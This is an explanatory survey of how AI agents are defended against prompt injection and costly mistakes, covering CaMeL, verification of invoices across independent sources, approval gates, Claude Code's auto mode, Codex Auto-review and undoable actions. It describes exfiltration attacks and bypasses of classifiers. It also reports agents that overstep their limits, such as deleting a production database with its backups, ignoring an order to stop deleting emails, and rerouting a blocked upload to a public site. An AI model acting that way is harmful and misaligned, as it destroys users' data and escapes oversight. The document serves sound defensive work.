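Paying an invoice needs all three properties, since the agent reads an outsider's document, has access to a bank account and moves money. Under Meta's rule, the agent may do this within one session only with a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta does allow an agent to swap properties partway through, for example by browsing the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected instruction is still in the context at that point, so an owner worried about deletion would also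 have to remove the agent's power to change those systems.

Meta gives no measurements of how much the rule improves security or reduces usefulness. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits the network requests through which ChatGPT could leak data, suggests that the loss of usefulness is noticeable. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said it was not meant for everyone, because using it means losing some functions. Willison approves of the setting because it relies on fixed rules instead of another model's judgement.

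Developers can also think they have removed a property when they haven't. To stop attackers from having Claude put private data into a web address, Anthropic restricted Claude's web tool to addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page Claude had already opened. Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a website that had a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. In another case that Willison describes, Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to an approved list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own domain, so researchers had the agent upload the user's files to an account there that an attacker could control.

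Anthropic has since fixed the first vulnerability. A faulty rule is easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to deception, because once the developer has corrected the rule, attackers can no longer exploit that fault, however they word their requests.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind most of these designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees and assesses them by reasoning through ten hypothetical applications.

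The strictest design is the action selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. Text injected into the data can't reach the model, but the agent also can't respond to the results of its actions.

Plan-then-execute leaves the agent more freedom. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, the agent commits to two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address, before it reads any calendar entries. A malicious entry can then rewrite the body of the email, but it can't add a third step. Some plans allow much worse attacks, because an agent that has committed only to finding and moving files can still be made to move a confidential file to a public drive.

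Developers can reduce this remaining risk by isolating the model that reads untrusted text. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices from a folder, it can start a separate copy of the model for each file and let each copy answer only yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. Malicious text in a file can then only cause that file to be wrongly included. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a more general version, in which a privileged model plans the task and uses the tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

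### Paying an invoice through CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), from Google DeepMind, turns the privileged model's plan into a computer program. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

Suppose a user writes, "Pay the Alder Supplies invoice in my inbox." The privileged model sees this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a program, which in simplified form might be:

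```
email   = find_email("invoice from Alder Supplies")
invoice = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
send_money(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and hands it to the quarantined model, which fills in the account and the amount. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, the interpreter tags each of these values with its source and who may read it. Before calling a tool such as `send_money`, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the proposed call and the tags, then allows or denies the call.

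Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's last fifty messages to a stranger. Even if the quarantined model is completely fooled, the attack fails because that model has no email tool and the program contains no forwarding step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the general guarantee that, if the quarantined model has no control over the plan, the only calls that can run are those the privileged model planned without seeing the outside data.

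The hidden text might instead cause the quarantined model to report the attacker's account number in place of the one on the invoice. The program then runs as planned but with the wrong account number, so fixing the plan in advance doesn't help. Only a policy can stop the payment. For instance, the owner could allow transfers only to accounts that the user typed or saved earlier.

In the third attack, the thief sends a convincing invoice with a false account number. The invoice contains no hidden instruction, and neither model makes a mistake. Without a policy, CaMeL pays the thief. With the policy just described, it blocks the payment, but it also blocks payment of every genuine invoice from a supplier whose account the user hasn't saved. The tags can't distinguish the two cases, because both account numbers came from an email.

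*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example and sensibly lets the agent read the amount off the invoice but leaves the choice of who gets paid to the user. This works when the user has already named the account, but people often ask an agent to pay an invoice so that they don't have to type in the bank details. PROVISO also learns from past outcomes which actions to allow, so it is more flexible than a fixed policy but can't offer the same guarantee.

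### Where the guarantees leak

A fixed plan protects the user only if it prevents attackers from choosing the agent's actions. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policies on a task that asked the agent to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. In two trials, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them, so an attacker who controlled the file would again control the agent.

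The tags also miss some leaks. CaMeL's interpreter marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the secret causes the program to skip that step, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues found a second leak in the loop that reruns a failed program. Each run reveals whether the policy blocked it, and enough runs can reveal an entire secret, one bit at a time. An attacker who can't influence the program would probably struggle to use either leak, but both show that this kind of tracking is hard to get right. Garby and colleagues built their own agent in a new programming language and used the proof checker Lean to verify that its tracking has no such leaks.

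More serious problems arise when agents delegate to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL without policies, and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent put the summary into a message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The notification agent's privileged model read the injected instruction, added an email step to its plan and sent the data out.

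As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Its interpreter prevents agents from putting anything that came from a tool into the instruction channel.

Labels can also disappear between pieces of ordinary software. In *CONTINUITY*, Zheng and Yang (2026) give the example of a payment that a policy has approved for "merchant 9". A later component has to turn this name into an account number. If it inserts the attacker's account and signs the result, the bank receives a valid signature on a payment that nobody approved. Zheng and Yang's system, which requires proof that each such change is legitimate, let through none of 2,560 simulated attacks. The best of the less complete set-ups let through 65.6%. Zheng and Yang founded a security company and chose the faults themselves, so the test shows that these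 failures are possible but not how common they are.

### What the guarantees cost

These designs have excellent security results, and their losses in usefulness vary widely. Garby and colleagues used the banking part of AgentDojo, which combines 16 tasks with 9 attacks each. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted to teams of agents, and usefulness on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks.

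| Design | Models | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, in teams of agents | Average of five | 0.2%, down from 12.9% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Multi-CaMeL | Average of five | 0.0%, down from 12.9% | 24.8 points fewer |
| CaMeL with policies, banking | Two | None in completed runs | 37.5%, about half the figure without policies |
| Garby and colleagues' agent, banking | Three | 2 of 1,296 | About the same as CaMeL without policies |

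In the banking tests, fixing the plan in advance blocks the attack in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attacker needs a step that a plan for the task would never contain. The policies matter for the other 47, but they also halve the number of completed tasks. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL with policies completed 7.

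Garby and colleagues avoid most of this loss by letting the plan "endorse" a value from an untrusted source, explicitly marking it as trusted. Both successful attacks on their agent exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without endorsement the attack failed, but the agent could no longer do legitimate tasks of this kind either. CaMeL's designers encountered the same case and excluded it from their threat model.

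Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without policies, so the loss came mainly from committing to a plan too early. If the email from Alder Supplies contains only a link to the invoice, an ordinary agent would open the link, but the three-line program has no step for doing so. Some plans also continued with the wrong data, such as readings from the wrong machine or period. This is worrying when the last step is irreversible. A privileged model that never receives the invoice can't detect that it is for ten times the usual amount, although the owner could write a policy to catch that.

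CaMeL reduced task completion less for more capable models, by an average of 13.4 points for the strongest two of the five, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But it also added little measurable security for these two models. Without CaMeL, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none of the 949 against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is therefore to protect against attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

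The earlier agent handles a million tasks and faces 100 attacks a year. If CaMeL makes it fail 13 more tasks in every 100, at $1 each, the yearly cost is $130,000. If CaMeL also stops all of the 1.5% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, it prevents 1.5 successful attacks a year. By this rough calculation, it is worth using if each successful attack would cost more than about $87,000. If determined attackers could raise the success rate to 15%, that threshold would fall to about $8,700. On either assumption, CaMeL makes much more sense for an agent that can empty a company's account than for one that can waste $50.

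### Checking the invoice against other sources

CaMeL's tags record where a value came from, but not whether it is correct. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) addresses correctness by comparing sources. A purchase order, an invoice and a bank's verification response come from different parties, so an attacker who has tampered with one may not control the others.

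The owner chooses a corruption budget *k*, the largest number of independent parties that the attacker could control. Suppose *N* independent parties each report the payee's name. At least *N* − *k* of them will report the true name, and at most *k* will report a false one. If *N* is greater than 2*k*, only the true name can receive *N* − *k* reports, so the software can safely accept a name that does. Three parties are therefore enough if one is corrupted, and five are enough if two are. With two parties, one of them corrupted, the software can detect a disagreement and stop, but it can't determine which name is right.

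This only works if the sources are independent. A software package may appear to have three independent sources of evidence for its origin: the registry that distributes it, a signed record of how it was built, and the code repository. In the packages that Pandey and colleagues examined, the last two both depended on the code-hosting service GitHub, so an attacker who compromised one repository could forge both. Pandey and colleagues therefore count the fewest parties an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a value.

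Before their system reads any documents, it uses the user's request to fix which transaction to settle, which sources it can use and how much the agent may spend, so a fake email can't steer the agent to a different invoice. It then compares sources to identify the payee and checks that the amount is no more than the buyer authorized plus a tolerance.

The account number is harder to verify, because it often appears only on the invoice. If the attacker might control that one source, a genuine invoice and a forged one can look identical, so any rule that accepts the genuine one will also accept the forgery. Pandey and colleagues prove that safe payment then requires a trusted anchor, meaning a record the attacker can't control. In their system, the account must match the payee's name at the bank and be on a list that the business approved when it took on the supplier.

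That result also shows a limit of robustness. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still pay the account printed on a forged invoice if it had no anchor to check the account against. Owners who let an agent pay invoices therefore need the anchor even if no injection succeeds.

Pandey and colleagues tested the system with five models, each of which handled 80 payments based on five documents. In 54 of the 80, an attacker had altered one document and added an injection. When the models read all the documents together and decided for themselves, Claude Opus 4.8 made no fraudulent payments, GPT-5.5 made them in 72% of the attacked cases, and the other three did so in 98% to 100%. With their check, which they call the certifier, no model made a fraudulent payment, and it refused at most 4% of legitimate ones. Zero out of 54 is still consistent with a true rate of about 5%, so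 the proof is stronger evidence, though it assumes that the sources are authentic, the anchor is sound and the model reads the untampered documents correctly.

In a separate run of 80 payments per model, Pandey and colleagues compared the certifier with simplified versions of other defences. A rule in the style of CaMeL, which refused any payment whose key details came only from untrusted documents, made no payments at all, so no attack succeeded. A policy with approved vendors, known accounts and a spending cap let through up to 18% of attacks and refused every new payee. The certifier let through no attacks and completed 96% to 100% of the payments correctly, including all those to new payees. The result for new payees depends on having several sources. When only the invoice gives the account number, the certifier also needs the approved list, and a new supplier has to wait until someone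 adds it to that list.

Independent sources are also scarce. Among 70,966 people and organizations under sanctions, about 15% appeared on the lists of three or more separate authorities, and about three-quarters appeared on only one. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent sources, but none did after Pandey and colleagues counted the sources that depended on GitHub as one. These estimates are generous, because some of the remaining sources may share information in ways the researchers couldn't see. Nobody has done the same count for ordinary invoices. A large company probably has enough sources for many of its payments because it keeps purchase orders and delivery records, but a household paying a plumber probably doesn't.

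### Do useful agents need all three properties?

The usual objection to this approach is that an assistant that can't read strangers' messages, see private data or act on what it finds is hardly worth having. Meta partly concedes this. It expects that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective.

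Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that developers should build narrower agents. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask which useful agents can. For an email and calendar assistant, they think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on what the messages contain, so an agent with a sufficiently flexible plan would lose little usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest that this view is too optimistic for other kinds of work, since most of the failures they examined came from plans that couldn't adapt to new information.

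Another reply is that the restrictions needn't cover everything an agent does. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to be irreversible. An agent could read, search, draft and edit freely, while a separate component with no access to incoming messages made payments only to suppliers the business had already approved. Most invoices probably come from existing suppliers, so fairly few payments would need to be handled another way. The share of irreversible actions is higher in some jobs, and the separation would achieve very little for an agent whose whole purpose is to pay new suppliers.

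David C says more bluntly that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model. That seems right for an agent that would wire large sums to accounts it has only seen in an email. For smaller sums, giving up the agent altogether is hard to justify when someone could phone the supplier to check the account number before the money goes out.

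## The view that irreversible actions should wait for approval

Supporters of this view would let an agent pay, delete and send, provided that each irreversible action waits until a reviewer approves it. Phoning the supplier to check a payment, for example, works only if the payment has not yet been made. Supporters disagree about who the reviewer should be. Some want the user to approve every irreversible action. Others think users do this badly and would leave most decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that approves or blocks what the agent proposes.

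### How an agent asks its user

OpenAI built user approval into Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 that read screenshots of web pages and worked a mouse and keyboard. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily that harm could be reversed. It then trained Operator to ask before finishing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks, such as trading stocks. On email sites, a "watch mode" paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

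Operator's requests for approval appeared as ordinary chat messages. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a Gmail label. Operator finds and selects them, then prompts the user to confirm the deletion. Only the last click remains, so approving it takes the user just a moment.

OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical requests. It made 13 mistakes, 5 of them hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI says that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have.

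Those two figures together imply a very attentive user. If the agent asks 92% of the time, confirmations can remove 90% of the risk only if the user catches about 98% of the mistakes put in front of them. The figures come from different measurements, so the comparison is loose, but 98% is far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that paid testers caught in a later study by Anthropic. In the terms of the earlier formula, if the agent asks with probability *r* and the person notices with probability *c*, the gate's miss rate is

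*m* = 1 − *r* × *c*

With *r* at 92%, the miss rate is 8% even if the checker is perfect, and 54% if the checker notices half the time.

The 92% is how often the agent asked for confirmation on ordinary risky tasks. The rate could be much lower under attack, because asking was something the model had learned to do. When OpenAI replaced Operator's first model with one based on o3, it trained the new model on examples of when to confirm and when to refuse. An attacker who can get a model to send an email can presumably also get it to skip the confirmation. OpenAI described confirmations as "speed bumps" for attackers, which seems about right when the model under attack decides whether to ask.

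OpenAI's current agents ask for approval of more kinds of actions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots, launched in September 2026, as agents that keep working between conversations. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that users can have a dot ask before it opens each new website and must approve any sign-in with a saved password. The dot is also designed to ask before a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, the user has to take over and perform the action personally.

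OpenAI also separates reading from acting. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, reports that ChatGPT's Work mode can fill in forms and send messages in the tabs a user has open, while its Chat mode can only read them. In December 2025, Google described similar requests for approval in the agent features of its Chrome browser. Chrome's agent asks before it opens some sensitive sites, such as a bank's, and before it signs in with a saved password. It is also meant to pause before completing a purchase or sending a message, then either get permission or leave that step to the user.

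### Binding the approval to one action

When a model writes its own confirmation request, the user approves the model's description of an action, while the software carries out a tool call that the user may never see. The description can be wrong, as in one of OpenAI's examples of a defeated injection. The user had asked Operator only to check an inbox, which contained an email with instructions for the agent to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked first, which OpenAI counts as a success. But it wrongly described the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", and a user in a hurry might well have said yes.

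The remedy is to have ordinary software write the question from the tool call itself, and to treat the answer as permission for that call and no other. Suppose an agent wants to delete two old branches (parallel versions of the code) from a repository that a whole team shares. The software could keep a record like this:

```
call:      delete_branches(remote="shop", names=["old-login", "test-2"])
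shown:     Delete 2 branches from the team's copy of shop: old-login, test-2
approval:  this call, once, before 15:00
```

If the agent later adds a third branch, the call no longer matches the approval and the software requests approval again. A payment must match the approved account number and amount, and an email must match the approved recipients, text and attachments. Matching a file name alone isn't enough, because the file's contents can change between the approval request and the deletion. A description such as "everything under this label" isn't enough either, because it would include any message that arrived while the user was deciding.

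The details also have to be final. In Zheng and Yang's example, a person's approval of "merchant 9" would have failed in the same way as the policy's approval. Payment mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer authorised, extend this kind of binding to merchants and banks.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers a narrow form of approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user who disagrees with the automated reviewer can pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context, so similar actions later need their own approval. A sign-in by a dot is much broader, since the user approves it once and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. Until then, what the dot does on that site depends on the other checks.

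An approval requirement doesn't work if the model itself has to remember and apply it. Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes an AI worker at Meta who told an agent to stop deleting her emails in February 2026, but it continued. In April, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups with a single call. Lambert blames such accidents on relying on the model to control its own actions. An instruction in the prompt competes with everything the model learned in training, and it may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to fit the context. Lambert therefore moved the confirmation step of a home-made assistant into the harness, the software that runs the model.

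Prompt injection makes the case stronger, because hidden text can falsely claim that the user has already approved the action. A model may accept that claim, but a program that compares the proposed call with a stored record of approvals does not rely on it.

The approval gate should also hold whatever the action requires, or the agent can bypass it. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay after a security check with a tokenized card, which uses a substitute for the real card number. An agent that has never had the real number can't enter it on another shop's checkout page.

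Binding an approval to a specific action guarantees that the approved action is the one that happens, but it doesn't protect against a forged invoice. The approval screen can help by showing relevant facts, such as that the business has never paid this account before, but the person still needs some way to check the invoice.

### Letting a second model decide

The case for an automated reviewer starts from how people behave when an agent asks for approval too often. By default, Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic found that users accepted nearly all of these requests, and it worried that they had stopped reading them. Users could instead run the agent in a sandbox, which confines it to a closed-off part of the computer and needs new settings for each new task, or they could turn off all the requests. Anthropic built auto mode, which uses an automated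 reviewer, for people who would otherwise turn the requests off. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

Auto mode lets most actions through without a model reviewing them. A built-in allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. Users can add their own rules. Auto mode keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter, but ignores rules that would let the agent run anything. For example, it ignores a rule that allows every command starting with "python", because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, and the rule would exempt the commands that most need review.

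The agent can also edit files inside the project without review. Anthropic allows this because programmers keep projects under version control, which records successive versions of the code, so they can inspect the edits afterwards. This reasoning relies on the edits being reversible, so it holds for work that programmers have committed (saved as a version) but is weaker for work they haven't committed yet.

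Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes or no answer in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. An action runs immediately if this stage allows it. Otherwise, the model processes the same input again, reasoning step by step before it decides. The first stage raises many false alarms. The second removes nearly all of them, but it also lets a few more dangerous actions through. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second, which takes more compute, rarely runs.

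Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script. If the agent joins several commands, they count as one action. The default policy has more than twenty blocking rules, covering irreversible destruction, data leaks, weakened security, reliance on untrusted code and interference with shared systems. A few exceptions allow routine work that would otherwise break a rule, such as installing software that the project already lists.

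After applying the rules and exceptions, the classifier checks what the user authorised. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" is a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

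Auto mode blocks some actions even when the user asks for them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls these hard denies. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Companies can also add their own hard denies.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic says the software ends the process if the agent is running in the background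 with nobody to ask. Without these limits, a hijacked agent could keep rewording a harmful action until one version got through.

### What the classifier doesn't read

Auto mode resists injection mostly because Anthropic limits the classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the t results of its tools. Web pages, emails and other text from strangers enter through those results.

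Suppose the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier's input leaves out the file but includes the user's request for an ordinary programming task and the agent's attempt to send passwords to an unknown address, which is reason enough to block the attempt. The attacker can still influence the classifier, but only through the hijacked agent's tool calls, where it is much harder to put persuasive text than in a web page. Leaving out the agent's explanations similarly prevents an overeager agent from swaying the classifier with a claim that the user "implicitly approved it earlier".

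The classifier can't see where the agent got its information. If the agent proposes to delete job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list of the user's jobs or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, but it would matter more for an agent that pays invoices. If a user asked that agent to pay Alder Supplies and it proposed a transfer, a classifier of this kind couldn't tell whether the account number came from the supplier's invoice or from an injected note beneath it.

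Anthropic tried giving the classifier other inputs. When the classifier also saw the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on cases of overeager behaviour, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. When it saw only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked actions users had plainly requested.

Later versions give the classifier some of the missing information in another way. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's current status, and before the agent uploads code, the classifier receives information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic added much of this after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got through. It looks like a sensible compromise, because the classifier gets specific facts about the environment without reading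 the attacker's web page.

The agent does read that page, so a separate probe scans each tool result before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but doesn't remove the text. A successful attack has to get past the probe, take over the agent despite any warning, and produce a tool call that the classifier labels as safe and in line with the user's wishes. The malicious software package that worried Willison might do all of this.

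Delegation creates another opening for attack, as it did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' teams of CaMeL agents. Auto mode runs the classifier when an agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still distinguish the agent's decision from the user's request. Auto mode also reviews the helper's whole history when the helper returns its results, but by then it can only attach a warning.

### Codex starts from a sandbox

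OpenAI reached a similar design for Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that by default lets it read files, edit within a chosen folder and run commands there without network access. It must request permission for anything outside those limits, and in Auto-review mode a second Codex agent, rather than the user, reviews the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) supports separating the two agents because developers train the main agent to finish tasks, so it tends to treat a permission check as an obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only task is to assess the request.

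| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, commands covered by narrow user rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already permit |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls, plus some facts about the repository | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool results |
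| After repeated denials | Returns to manual approval after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops work on the current request after 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees | The user can tell the agent to go ahead, except for hard denies | The user can approve the exact action for one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |

Few actions need review because most stay inside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed to leave the sandbox, the reviewer refused 7 of those, and the agent had to stop and ask a person about 3. The sandbox's limits are also firmer than any classifier's, because the computer enforces them without interpreting what anyone wants. But the reviewer doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can wipe a folder it is allowed to edit without review. In auto mode, the same shell command would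 normally go to the classifier.

The two companies made opposite choices about tool results. Codex's reviewer reads them and can run read-only checks, so it could find out whose job "abc123" is. But this also means an attacker's text can reach the reviewer directly. Hempel and colleagues were worried about this when they limited the decisions their reviewing model could make. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system ever to offer firm guarantees. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, some injections succeeded against Codex with Auto-review and none succeeded against Claude Code with auto mode. But the underlying models differed so much in their own resistance that the result is only weak evidence about which choice of input is better.

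### A request to clean up old branches

The deletion in Anthropic's incident log shows how these gates differ in use. A user types "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches in the team's shared repository, selects the ones whose names match a pattern and prepares to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own laptop.

If a person must approve, the software pauses before the deletion and shows the call, with the name of the shared repository and each branch. The user knows what they meant, so if they read the screen, they will say no, and the agent can clean up the laptop instead. If this is the sixtieth question of the afternoon, they may see the words "delete" and "branches", remember asking for something like that, and click yes.

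In auto mode, the classifier receives the request and the deletion command but not the list of branches. It blocks the command because the request is vague and the deletion irreversible, regardless of how many questions the user has already answered that day. The agent then tries something safer or asks the user. Hiding the agent's messages from the classifier can cause a problem here. If the agent lists fourteen branch names and the user replies "yes, go ahead", the classifier receives the reply without the list, so it may not be able to tell whether the deletion that follows covers the same fourteen. A reply that names the branches would be safer, and so would a bound approval.

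In Codex, deleting branches on a server requires network access, so the agent has to ask to leave the sandbox. The reviewer can read the list and could check who last worked on each branch. If the reviewer refuses but the user did mean the shared repository, the user can approve one retry of that deletion.

### What each side says against the other

Supporters of automated review say that people tire of prompts. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, and *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports almost the same share for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But when nearly every command should be approved, users get little practice at spotting a harmful one.

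Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users remove the gate. Some allow every Python command, and others switch Codex to Full Access, which has no sandbox and no review. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), says that a handful of users had lost files to Codex, most commonly in that mode. The agent would try to make a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then delete the home folder by mistake. A gate has a miss rate of 100% once it is switched off, so a fair comparison has to count the users who switch it off because it asks too often.

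Supporters of human approval reply that a classifier has to infer what the user authorised. This is a serious objection, and the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In one case, it treated the request "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. The user doesn't have to infer consent, because they know whether they meant to allow the force-push.

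So the two gates tend to fail in different ways. A tired user overlooks that a command is dangerous, and a classifier recognises the danger but misjudges whether the user permitted it. This suggests using the classifier to find dangerous commands and then asking the user whether they want them run. Kiro comes close to this. Its reviewing model approves routine actions, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when it is unsure. That wouldn't have caught the force-push if the reviewing model had been confident that the user had consented. For actions where a mistake would be very harmful, always asking the user is safer than letting a model decide when to ask.

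Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users have set up such rules for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman of Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic also advises checking by hand for high-stakes changes to production systems. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts, in addition to the questions the dot asks the user. In practice, then, the two camps disagree mostly about how many actions deserve a person's attention.

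Requiring approval for every irreversible action is harder when nobody is there to give it. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, once started an agent at ten in the evening and found three finished proposals in the morning. If that agent had stopped at half past ten to ask about a deletion, its work would have stopped until morning. The software could instead queue the deletion and let the agent continue with anything that doesn't depend on it. Deleting old branches can safely wait until morning, when the person who knows what "clean up" meant can review three or four questions instead of sixty. A payment due at midnight can't wait, so the person responsible for it has to decide before going to bed whether the agent may make it.

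## The view that actions should be sorted into tiers and made easier to undo

A payment due at midnight is a hard case mainly because it is difficult to reverse. Supporters of permission tiers would change how the payment works rather than change the model. They sort an agent's actions by how much damage a mistake would do and how easily someone could reverse it, then set a rule for each tier. They also redesign the tools so that fewer actions belong in the strictest tier. If a user can restore a deleted file or cancel a payment before it leaves the bank, the agent's owner can tolerate a higher attack success rate.

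### What an undo button is worth

An undo button reduces the loss only if someone presses it in time. Let *D* be the loss if the attacker's action stands, *R* the cost of reversing it, and *u* the chance that someone notices and reverses it in time. The average loss from a successful attack is then

*u* × *R* + (1 − *u*) × *D*

Suppose an injected instruction deletes a folder that would cost $50,000 to recreate. A trash folder keeps the files for 30 days, and restoring them costs $200 in staff time. If someone notices the deletion in time in 95% of cases, the average loss falls to $2,690. For the earlier agent, which faces 100 attacks a year under a loss limit of $1,000, the tolerable attack success rate rises from 0.02% to about 0.37%. If someone notices in time in only half of cases, the average loss is $25,100 and the tolerable rate is about 0.04%.

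Staff will notice within hours if a folder they use every day disappears, but they may not miss an old tax record until an auditor asks for it. An attacker who wants to do lasting damage would delete the tax record. An alert that the agent deleted 340 files may therefore help the owner more than keeping deleted files in the trash for longer.

### Making actions less final

Soft deletion hides a file and erases it only after a set period, so a loss that would have been permanent lasts only until someone restores the file. This works only if the agent can't empty the trash, because otherwise the attacker will add that step to the instructions.

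A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment. Hourly snapshots limit the loss to about an hour's work if someone notices the damage quickly. The longer the damage goes unnoticed, the more later work a restoration can overwrite, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. Snapshots also have to be stored where the agent can't reach them. When a coding agent erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, it also erased the backup, because both were on the same storage volume (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, *Overeager Coding Agents*, 2026).

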